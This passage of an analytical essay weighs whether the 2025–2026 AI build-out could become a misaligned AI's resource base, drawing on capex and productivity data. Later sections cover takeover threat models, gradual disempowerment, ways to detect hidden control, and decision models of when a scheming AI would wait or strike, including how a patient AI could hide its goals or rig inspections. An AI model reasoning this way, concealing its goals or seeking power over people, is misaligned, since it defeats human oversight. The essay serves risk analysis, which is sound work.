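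Trammell thinks even small savings could grow into substantial wealth when capital multiplies this fast. Patel pointed out that the average American's main asset is a house, which does nothing to help build AI or robots. The price of machines would also fall as they multiplied, so savers' wealth would grow more slowly than the number of machines. Suppose someone owns one robot today and 32 after five years, while the price of a robot relative to bread falls to an eighth of what it was. His robots would then be worth four times as much bread as the first one was. A neighbour who had lived on wages and saved nothing would have no robots, and if machines had taken his job, he would depend on what others chose to give him.

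## Do build-out and prosperity go together in the boom of 2025 and 2026?

The boom of 2025 and 2026 is only a partial test of the one-process claim, because AI still needs people to build and run its machines, so robots have not begun to multiply by themselves. Nothing in the boom shows a misaligned AI steering investment. Companies are building for their own reasons, as the third premise requires. But the boom can show who wants the build-out, what kinds of equipment it produces and how much households have gained so far.

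### Who is building, and why

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lead the spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals their results and finds that they spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the full year. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely.

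The reasons they give investors are commercial. Amazon called the moment "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and forecast that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Meta admitted that its AI agent, Muse, is expensive to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. The pursuit of profit is enough to explain these plans, though an AI adviser with goals of its own could have nudged them without anyone noticing.

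### Mostly computers

Epoch AI found that by January 2026 the world's AI computing capacity equalled that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). This capacity needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). About 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. The record power capacity of a single data centre doubles every ten months (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

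Better chip design adds to this. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the amount of work the world's chips could do when running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A doubling time of nine months matches the fastest that Binder expects from a fully automated economy. In his model, growth comes from machines building more machines, whereas today's AI sector grows because the rest of the economy sends it more money and equipment every quarter. That can continue only while the sector is small enough for the rest of the economy to supply.

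The build-out is no longer very small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which is already more than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s reached. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and that American companies will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Those campuses would cost about $7.5 trillion. Including money spent by 2032 on projects that finish later, the total for 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. The canals, the railways and the electricity grid each took a smaller share of the economy when they were built.

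The boom has not spread to most of the rest of American industry. Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, but Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Adjusted for construction costs, spending on new factories fell 22% over the past year, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13%. Power is the main exception, with spending up 6%. The AI boom may not have caused all of these declines, but Furman expects the extra demand to raise interest rates and so hold back other building, such as housing.

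This matters for the second premise, because Binder's fast-growing economy would put far more of its effort into machinery and metals. Today's economy is putting its effort into computers, mostly imported, while building fewer factories at home. An AI with its own goals would certainly have a use for the computers, but for now it would need human-run factories to keep replacing them. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years.

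### What households have gained

Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the extra data-centre spending. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed three-quarters of the extra went on imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so the extra spending adds about 0.3% to GDP, close to the result of the full simulation. The boom in AI shares adds about as much again, because people whose shares have risen spend more.

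| Case | GDP higher by | Unemployment rate lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Build-out alone, third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| Build-out and share gains, third quarter of 2026 | 0.6% | 0.3 points |
| Build-out alone, end of 2028, if it levels off at 1.6% of GDP | 0.45% | 0.25 points |
| Build-out alone, end of 2028, if it grows by a further 0.5% of GDP each year | 0.7% | 0.35 points |

In an economy of about $33 trillion, the second row amounts to roughly $200 billion a year, compared with about $430 billion of extra spending on data centres. Furman warns that this is one model and isn't definitive. The model measures only the effect of building data centres, not any gains from using them.

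Those gains should eventually appear as higher productivity, but the evidence so far is thin. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the government's estimate that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6%. A single quarter can mislead, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts the increase over the full year at 2.1%. In manufacturing, where machines would have to start building machines, the quarterly rate was only 0.3%.

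Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), they attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI. They found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs have been small and mixed. They did most of this work in June 2026, so it predates the latest models.

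Workers are also getting a smaller share of national income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy in Nearly a Century* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American national income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Pay is still rising, but profits are growing faster. Newsroom America reports that unit labour costs (hourly pay and benefits divided by output per hour) fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. Together with the 3.6% rise in output per hour, this implies that hourly pay and benefits grew at about 2.9% a year before inflation. Since Furman describes inflation as above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, their buying power probably grew by less than 1% a year.

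Most of the decline in labour's share should not be blamed on AI, because it happened before ChatGPT was released. In a separate measure, which covers nonfarm businesses, workers received 66.2% of income at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Their share was still 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), but since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57%. Only the latest drop, to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, coincides with the AI boom.

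In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) says he thinks pessimists are missing real benefits. He recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Researchers have since measured large gains to households from online shopping and fast home connections. The comparison is a fair warning to pessimists, because a free or cheap service can improve people's lives without adding much to GDP or wages. But it can't show that AI will repeat the pattern, and it suggests that the benefits may arrive years after the spending.

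### Local opposition

Companies and their investors have paid for the build-out and pressed for more, as premise 3 requires. But permission often depends on the people who live next to a proposed site, and many of them oppose it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. It also cites a Pew Research Center finding that the share who think data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

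Electricity is one source of conflict between build-out and prosperity. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, cited by AIAIAI.FYI, projects that they will use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Meeting this demand would require new power stations and lines. If a utility spreads their cost over all its customers, households help pay for electricity they don't use.

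Collyns (2026) observes in *Data Centers* that the surge in investment is boosting the American economy while provoking heated opposition. By mid-November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI showed 20 large AI sites under construction and had listed eight projects that met resistance from local people or courts.

This resistance counts against the strongest version of the claim, in which people welcome the build-out because it makes them richer. Local people already live with visible drawbacks, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. But refusing a data centre may just move it to the next county, so local refusals could change where companies build more than how much. Amazon and Google both expect to spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

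### Who pays for it

For years the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their earnings, but that is ending. Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle to the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally and finds that their combined capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash that their businesses bring in. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past year, 70% less than in the year before, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in.

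These companies now behave in one respect like the planner in the turnpike theorem, but they need other people's savings to do it. They rent data centres from developers, share projects with investment funds and borrow from banks and private lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements hide some of the companies' obligations and expose investors to losses if chips go out of date or a major tenant leaves.

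Shareholders have a lot of money at stake in the boom. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Amazon said in October that its cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years, but Fitzgerald notes that its results still disappointed Wall Street.

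A long build-out therefore depends on investors' patience. They might put in trillions, as they do in *AI 2027*, once AI has shown that it can multiply factories. Until then, a loss of confidence could slow the build-out, but the data centres and chips that companies had already bought would remain, and others could use them if the owners went bankrupt.

Furman's model treats rises and falls alike, so an end to the boom and the loss of the share gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. He says this would be nothing like a recession. Households would also lose their gains from the boom, but these are small enough that the loss would not hurt much.

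### Early boom or bubble?

The record so far fits a short-run trade-off between the build-out and people's living standards. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold while American output per hour rose 2.1% over about the same period. One would expect something similar from Binder's model, in which consumption also rises slowly at first.

But the same figures would fit a build-out that never pays off, in which investors spend trillions on computers and AI raises output only a little. If the one-process claim is right, though, the new capacity should eventually help to make more machines and more goods for people to use. The earliest signs would probably be more factory construction, faster productivity growth in manufacturing, and the repeat orders for robots that would have impressed Lee. Factory construction is falling and manufacturing productivity has barely changed, so the long-run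 part of the claim remains untested.

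## When would human-owned factories become an AI's own resource base?

Companies own the data centres in the current AI boom, and their staff decide what the computers do. A boom in robots and factories would probably start the same way. It would enlarge a misaligned AI's resource base only if operating control, the practical ability to decide what a machine does, passed from people to the AI. Until then, more factories would give their owners more power.

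### Owner, operator and off switch

A machine's owner can usually decide what it does and turn it off. In a chip factory, ownership and these powers can belong to different parties. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in its factories, and its engineers run them and do some of the routine maintenance. But the Dutch manufacturer, ASML, says on its website that its own software "steers and controls" its lithography systems (TNW, 2024).

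ASML can apparently disable the machines remotely as well. It assured the Dutch government that it could do so if China invaded Taiwan, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and both companies declined to comment. The sources also said the machines need so much upkeep that they would soon stop anyway without ASML's spare parts.

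An invading army could therefore take the building and the machines and still have no working factory. An AI that controlled all the software in the building would also still need parts from the Netherlands. People would lose this kind of off switch only when factories under the AI's control could make the parts, which is close to when Cotra would call the AI population self-sufficient.

An off switch is also useful only if people are willing to use it. Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A government might accept the loss of those chips in a war, but is unlikely to do so over a vague suspicion about some software. The more daily life depended on automated factories, the more disruptive it would be to turn them off.

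Owners can also be wrong about who else can control their machines. In 2022, trains belonging to a regional railway in Poland failed to run. According to *Limits on manufacturers' establishing digital rights management mechanisms*, a question to the European Commission (Breyer, 2024), security researchers found code from the manufacturer, Newag, that would lock a train if it was at an independent repair centre. Railway Technology describes a legal dispute between Newag, the railway and the researchers, so the accusation is contested.

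American regulators already treat some machines as a security risk even when Americans would own them. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots and of power inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid (CBS News, *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*, 2026). *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats* (Sweezy, 2026) attributes the ban to the risks of espionage and blackouts.

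*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Someone who sets the goals but depends on another party for the whole loop has control only as long as that party cooperates.

China's "dark factories", which can run with the lights off, show how long that loop has become. Wu and Hong (2026), reporters for the news agency Xinhua, visited one owned by Shenyang Machine Tool, which makes machines for making other machines. At ten at night they saw almost nobody, while driverless carts carried workpieces to more than a dozen large machining centres. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, staff run the whole process from a control room two kilometres away.

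These staff monitor and act through sensors and machines, but they choose the goals and can drive over to look. The AI that Wu and Hong describe at Shenyang does modest jobs, such as spotting flames. If AI systems also interpreted the sensor data, chose the settings and maintained the robots, the people in the control room might have much less control, even with the same screens.

### Losing control of the software

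An AI could gain operating control of factories without any visible event, as in Shulman's late-takeover story. Every new factory that ran on software the AI had subverted would then add to the AI's resource base from the day it opened, even if the AI did not use its control for years.

How much an AI could gain this way depends on how similar the machines are. A single weakness could be enough if millions of robots shared one design, but the AI would have to succeed many separate times if every company ran different software and checked it independently.

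*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds et al., 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any intellectual task a person can, were combined with large numbers of mobile, dexterous robots that carry powerful computers. Such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from acting for a criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned AI.

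They are concerned partly because they project that robots of all types, including drones and self-driving cars, will vastly outnumber the civilian and military staff of the US federal government, who would have to deal with any emergency. Robots are also becoming more general, and a hacked humanoid could do many of the things a person can, whereas a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do little. After a large attack, people might distrust all robots just when they needed them, and if robots had taken over repair work, few trained people might be left to restore essential services.

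Vermeer and colleagues do not oppose robots. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think ordinary security practice could deal with many of the risks if companies applied it properly. But each added ability makes a robot both more useful and more dangerous, so they see few ways to restrict dangerous combinations without some economic loss. They want governments to act while designs are still cheap to change. (The section "Could people keep the growth and hold back the dangerous part?" covers the options.)

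The paper by Vermeer and colleagues offers reasoned judgement about machines that mostly do not exist yet, and does not test whether anyone could take over a fleet of robots. Because they concentrate on attacks, they prefer specialised robots to general ones. That difference would matter less for an AI that wanted a resource base. A press that can only stamp steel is a poor weapon, but it is very useful for building more factories. Specialised robots would make a sudden uprising less of a danger, but could still leave an AI in command of heavy industry if it also controlled the machines that kept the presses supplied and repaired.

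### Losing control with nobody plotting

People might also lose operating control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work in them, which gives people influence even when nobody is steering.

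A person can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, sailors and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned money too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for around 70% of American spending and that labour, by the measure they use, received about 60% of income for over a century, though its share has fallen by other measures, as the last section showed. If AI did the work, the money would no longer flow mainly to workers. Companies would still respond to customers, but fewer of the important customers would be ordinary people.

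Competition would push companies in this direction, as it does in Critch's story. Workers would also stop training for jobs that AI was about to take, so fewer people could do those jobs if humans wanted them back.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. People stay rich, or get richer, but AI systems control a growing share of the economy, and rapid growth may hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford basics such as land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. The people in Christiano's and Critch's stories go from relative to absolute disempowerment.

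Binder compares automated states to oil states, whose rulers can ignore their people. But even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and they can refuse orders or quietly ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as one of the main limits on what any government can do. Automating those jobs would remove that limit.

Norway has remained a democracy despite its great oil wealth, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still taxes its citizens and depends on their work. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive new wealth of this kind, but it doesn't show that they could survive the loss of nearly every job.

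Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. State payments could replace lost wages, but they would raise Imas's worry about monthly cheques. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state would also face pressure to hand its decisions to AI systems.

An AI that cared about people might bring about something similar. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to override an AI as a drawback that the AI must account for, whatever its goal. An AI with a correctly specified goal of promoting people's welfare could therefore achieve it better if people kept their formal authority but had little actual power. This is a theoretical result about one kind of agent, and it doesn't show how common such agents would be.

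Human-owned factories could become an AI's resource base without anyone planning it. If people could no longer change what the factories did, that would depend on the aims of the AI systems running them, or on competition between those systems. A misaligned AI already managing an industry would therefore not have to seize it.

People can hand decisions to AI without losing them for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a country could run most of its industry through AI for decades without being permanently disempowered, as long as it could take the decisions back.

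Human owners might keep their factories from becoming an AI's resource base. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that the human owner of an AI-run company would not willingly let the AI spend the company's assets on a private goal. The owner could also go to court. But courts deter lawbreaking because the penalties exceed the gains. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this holds for an AI only while the penalties institutions can impose on it stay large relative to what it can produce. A fixed fine equal to a tenth of an AI-run firm's output today would be only about a ten-thousandth of its output after that output had doubled ten times. The penalties would have to grow with the economy, and people would need the power to collect them.

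### Wouldn't everyone else grow too?

The build-out would strengthen people as well as a misaligned AI, because people would own most of the new machines and have other AI systems working for them. If everyone's factories multiplied at the same speed, a misaligned AI with 1% of the world's industry would still have 1% after ten doublings, so an AI that was too weak to take over before this growth would be no closer to it afterward.

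Christiano (2019) named the idea behind this objection in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that whatever plan an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching plan and gain about as much. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts. If the second player had a plan that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that plan, so no such plan can exist. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for arguments about alignment, not as a forecast.

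This objection is serious because nearly every advantage that growth offers a misaligned AI is also open to people. They can build robots, invest for the long run and ask their own AI systems for advice. The build-out favours a misaligned AI only if the two sides are unequal in some way.

A misaligned AI's share of factories can grow because people consume some of what their own factories make. Suppose people consume half of their factories' output, so their factories double every 20 months, while the AI reinvests everything and doubles its factories every ten months. If people start with 99 factories and the AI with one, after five years people have 792 and the AI has 64, or about 7% of the total. The AI has 39% after ten years and half after about eleven.

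Christiano answers by counting only the people who care about the distant future. Suppose that a tenth of people's factories, 9.9 of the 99, belong to owners who also reinvest everything. The AI can then never have more than about 9% of the total, because these owners' holdings grow as fast as its own. He concludes that impatience gives unaligned AI systems a one-time advantage and does not change the basic contest. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the post that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the future might be worth. In this example the savers would also end up owning nearly everything that the AI did not, which is the unequal future that Trammell and Patel expect.

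The objection fails more completely if people have no AI systems that are really on their side, as in Shulman's story. Another thousand robots would then strengthen the AI's side, whoever paid for them. The strategy-stealing assumption may be reasonable after people have solved alignment, but it can't be used to show that they don't need to solve it.

Dai also objected that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle long-term plan. If their AI only does what they ask for and can understand, it may lose to an AI without that restraint. If it instead acts on what they would want after long reflection, they have to trust it with decisions they cannot check. Christiano thought that the AI that people deployed could judge which resources mattered as well as any unaligned AI and still leave people in control. He and Dai did not settle whether it could do both. In the comments, Christiano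 added another possible failure, in which people give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Shares also stay constant only if nobody takes anyone else's. People need breathable air, clean water and food, and robots do not, so a misaligned AI could threaten these without facing the same threat in return. If some kinds of weapon favoured the attacker, a 1% share might be enough to do great damage. People's greater wealth would help them build defences, but only where defence was possible.

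Even when the assumption holds, only a few people may benefit. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that if AI remains a tool, everyone else depends on how much the people who control it care about them.

The build-out therefore need not shift the balance towards a misaligned AI, but it would if the AI already secretly controlled most of the machines or if people could not tell which AI systems were on their side. Both conditions are about what people know, and they could arise before the first robot factory opened.

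### Would anyone notice?

The researchers in the Polish case inspected the trains' software because the trains had stopped. If code did nothing until somebody gave it an order, people might never have a reason to inspect it. A long run of good results could even discourage inspections, since they cost money and would appear to find nothing.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much good results should reassure people. Suppose that, before a boom, people think there is a 70% chance that the AI systems running industry are aligned. They think there is a 20% chance that the systems are misaligned but patient, and would behave well until they were ready, and a 10% chance that they are misaligned and hasty, and would probably cause trouble soon. A year of growth with no serious incident has a 95% chance of happening if the systems are aligned or misaligned but patient, and a 20% chance if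 they are misaligned and hasty.

| Kind of AI | Chance before | Chance of a good year | Product | Chance after a good year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 70% | 95% | 0.665 | 76% |
| Misaligned and patient | 20% | 95% | 0.190 | 22% |
| Misaligned and hasty | 10% | 20% | 0.020 | 2% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Each starting chance is multiplied by the chance of the evidence in that case, then divided by the total of these products, here 0.875. The total chance of misalignment falls from 30% to 24%, so people are right to feel somewhat safer. But the chance that the AI is misaligned and patient rises from 20% to 22%, because the good year makes a misaligned but impatient AI much less likely.

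More good years add little evidence. After two, the figures are about 77.4%, 22.1% and 0.5%. However many follow, the chance of a patient misaligned AI stays just above 22%, because aligned systems started out 3.5 times as likely as patient misaligned ones and both make good years equally likely. Counting ten prosperous years as ten separate pieces of evidence for good goals would be a mistake.

That ratio changes only with evidence that one kind of AI is more likely to produce than the other. Suppose outside inspectors examine the software, and an aligned AI would pass 95% of the time but a patient misaligned one only 50%. A pass would raise the ratio from 3.5 to about 6.7, cutting the chance that the AI is patient and misaligned to about 13%. If a misaligned AI could rig the inspection, it would also pass 95% of the time, and people would learn nothing from the result.

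The calculation covers only the AI's goals, so it leaves out the case in which nobody plots and humans would lose control through many small, sensible decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that such losses of control may escape detection until people have already ceded their authority. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a possible "Hollow Economy" in which measured economic activity grows explosively while human control declines. In that account, firms keep fewer and fewer people to check the machines' work, but better tools for checking it and for rebuilding human skills could prevent the loss of control.

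### Signs that would tell the cases apart

Profits, growth and polite behaviour would look the same in all three cases, so useful signs have to come from elsewhere.

| What to look at | Honest boom | Hidden control by an AI | Control lost by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and use of computing | Outsiders can explain nearly all of it | Some of it has no explanation | Explained, but too complex for people to judge |
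| An unwelcome order, such as closing a plant for a month | Machines obey, at some cost | Machines obey until an order really matters | Nobody dares to give the order |
| Decisions handed to AI | People sometimes take them back | Some come back, but not those that matter | They almost never come back |
| The split between consumption and new machines | Voters and owners can change it | Changes only if that suits the AI | Votes and protests make little difference |

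Some of these signs can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, how complicated new laws are and whether elections still change policy. They also propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital. A change in any of these would not prove that people had lost control, since a company can delegate a great deal to a good manager and still be able to dismiss him. A better measure would be how often people succeeded in reversing an AI's decision when they wanted to.

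As signs of hidden control, Chin and colleagues mention seven indicators from other researchers, including deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. A patient AI would have good reason to show none of them during a boom. People would learn more by comparing its reports with physical quantities it did not control, such as the electricity entering a data centre or the steel leaving a mill. Large discrepancies would be hard to explain away, but this test would miss an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted for now.

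Drills could test for both kinds of loss. An owner might switch off one plant's AI managers without warning to see whether staff could run it by hand, or have a competitor's engineers replace its control software. Recovery would show that people still had operating control, at least at the scale of one plant. If the plant failed, the owner would have learned about the dependence while it affected one factory rather than a whole country. Such drills would become more expensive and harder to staff as fewer people knew how to do the work.

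## Would a misaligned AI wait for the build-out?

Under the invented numbers in the last section, a misaligned AI was twice as likely to be patient as hasty. The reverse could be true, and the one-process claim holds only if the AI is patient. Whether it would be patient depends on what it stands to gain and lose from each further year of waiting.

### What waiting gains and what it risks

Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone too early would bring about their own end. Each year of build-out makes them less dependent on people, and each year of good service leads people to trust them more and let them make more decisions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might spend years or even decades gathering resources, knowledge and influence, since it might be immortal and could plan that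 far ahead.

Treating a misaligned AI as immortal is a strong assumption. A model's file may last indefinitely, but the developer decides whether to run it. While the AI waits, researchers may discover its goals or unintentionally change them in the next round of training. The developer may replace it with a model that has different goals, or a competitor's AI may overtake it.

The larger resource base is a weak reason to wait, because an AI that seized the economy could grow it faster by reinvesting everything. Suppose an AI could seize a fully automated economy intact today. If the economy then doubled every ten months, the AI would have 64 times as much after five years. If it waited those five years while people consumed half of the output, the economy would double only every 20 months, and the AI would take over an economy eight times as large as today's. An AI that was sure of winning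 and of managing without people would therefore do better to act at once. An AI would have a reason to wait only if growth improved its chances.

### When another year is worth the risk

Let *p* be the chance that a takeover would succeed this year, *q* the chance that it would succeed next year, and *s* the chance that the AI will still be in a position to try by then. If the AI cares only about succeeding, waiting a year pays when

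*s* × *q* > *p*.

Suppose a year of build-out would raise the AI's chance of success from 50% to 70%, and the AI has a 15% chance of losing its position during that year. Then *s* is 0.85, and waiting gives it a 0.85 × 70%, or 59.5%, chance of success, compared with 50% if it acts now. If the year would raise the chance only from 70% to 78%, waiting gives it about 66%, which is worse than the 70% it would have by acting now.

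At this level of risk, the chance of success has to rise by about 18% of its current value each year to make waiting worthwhile. An AI that already had an 85% chance would never gain by waiting, because even certain success next year would be worth no more to it than an 85% chance now.

Comparing only one year with the next can mislead if progress is uneven. An AI with a 50% chance of success now, 55% next year and 80% the year after would gain nothing by waiting one year but would gain by waiting two, since 0.85 × 0.85 × 80% is about 58%. So it has to consider the whole path, as the table does for an invented build-out in which the chance of success rises quickly at first and then levels off.

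| Years waited | Chance of success if it then acts | Overall chance, 5% yearly risk | Overall chance, 15% yearly risk | Overall chance, 40% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 60% | 51% | 37% | 13% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 85% | 66% | 38% | 7% |
| 6 | 90% | 66% | 34% | 4% |
| 7 | 93% | 65% | 30% | 3% |

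With a yearly risk of 5%, the AI should wait five or six years, by which time people would have seen a good deal of growth. With a risk of 15% it should wait four years, and with 40% only two. Closer scrutiny would therefore lead the AI to make its attempt earlier, but it would still help people, because the AI's overall chance of success falls from 66% to 14%. However, a failed attempt could also do great harm.

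The table also helps explain the long wait in *AI 2027*. An AI that already controlled the company and the government would have almost no risk of losing its position. If that risk were 0.5% a year, waiting would be worthwhile even to raise the AI's chance of managing without people from 97% to 99%.

### What the AI could lose by trying

The waiting rule treats a failed takeover and a quiet replacement as equally bad, and it leaves out what the AI would get if it never attempted a takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives a fuller framework, with three groups of conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power against people's wishes.

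The conditions on its agency are that it makes plans, sticks to them and considers going rogue as one of its options. The conditions on its motives are that it cares about results in the world, and over a long enough period to win power and then use it. Finally, its incentives have to favour the attempt. That depends on its odds of success and on four attitudes:

- how satisfied it is with its best alternative to going rogue
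- how much it wants what a successful attempt would bring
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- how much it fears failure

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much the money would be worth to her in hiding, how strongly she objects to stealing and how much she fears arrest. Many people would refuse, even though they would like to have $10 million.

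Carlsmith gives no numbers for the attitudes, but some invented ones show how they affect waiting. Suppose an AI values success at 100, being quietly replaced at 0 and a failed attempt at −50. Failure might well be that much worse than replacement, because people could then study the AI, warn others and guard against its successors. With a 70% chance of success, acting now is worth 70 − 15 = 55. If the chance is 78% next year and the risk of being replaced before then is 15%, waiting is worth 0.85 × (78 − 11), or about 57. So an AI that fears failure would wait, whereas under the simple rule it would act now. If a future of ordinary work for people were worth 60 to it, it would not make the attempt in either year.

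According to Carlsmith, the traditional argument for AI takeover avoids these complications by imagining an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure, can probably find a method it doesn't object to, and needs only a slight preference for more power to make the attempt worthwhile. But by the waiting rule, it would have no reason to wait unless it still needed people's labour. An AI would have the most reason to wait out a build-out if its current chances of success were moderate and rising.

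### Goals that are too small or too short

Carlsmith's earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), shows that whether an AI would wait depends heavily on its goal. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. It could make a dozen during training before people corrected it, or behave well for a small chance of making 10⁷⁰ later. It would behave well and wait, because 10⁷⁰ paperclips are worth pursuing even at terrible odds. An AI that only wanted at least one paperclip would probably just make the dozen. Likewise, many people would like to be president, but hardly any of them run, because running is hard and usually fails.

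The AI also has to care about a distant enough future. Carlsmith imagines one that wants gold coins over the next six months but could not escape or take over for at least a year. Waiting would be pointless, so it might pursue the coins openly instead. He sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to care equally about all future times, although arguments for danger often assume they do. Businesses want AI that can plan for a year's profit or help a firm grow over five years, but they have no use for one that cares about distant galaxies.

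A five-year horizon might be too short for the one-process claim to hold, because self-sufficient AI could be ten years away even on Cotra's forecast. An AI that cared only about the next five years would gain nothing from a resource base it could not use alone until the tenth year. It might still seek power over the existing human economy within those five years if that would serve its goal. As Carlsmith notes, however, very fast progress would shorten the wait, so a horizon that is too short today might be long enough during an industrial explosion.

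### Successors and rivals

An AI that waits for the build-out may not benefit from it. Carlsmith describes a company that trains a new model every year, where only the third model will be able to escape. The first gains from behaving well only if the third shares its goals. That might happen by default, if similar training produces similar goals. Otherwise the first model would have to influence how people train the second, and the second would have to do the same for the third, under continual monitoring.

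Replacement may be the greatest risk of waiting, because companies now replace their leading models within months. If the company is certain to replace the model within a year, and the new model has a 60% chance of sharing its goals, then *s* is at most 0.6, and the chance of success would have to rise by at least two-thirds each year to justify waiting. The waiting AI in *AI 2027* largely avoids this problem by designing its own successor.

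Competition can make waiting even worse. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project, two misaligned systems estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over. More time would bring them more resources, but their American rival has far more computing power and would soon be well ahead. So they stir up international conflict immediately, then bargain for a share of outer space. Their chance next year is lower than their chance now, so under the waiting rule, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even with no risk of discovery. The scenario is fiction, but AI companies do compete in this way, and a boom would give their rivals more chips too.

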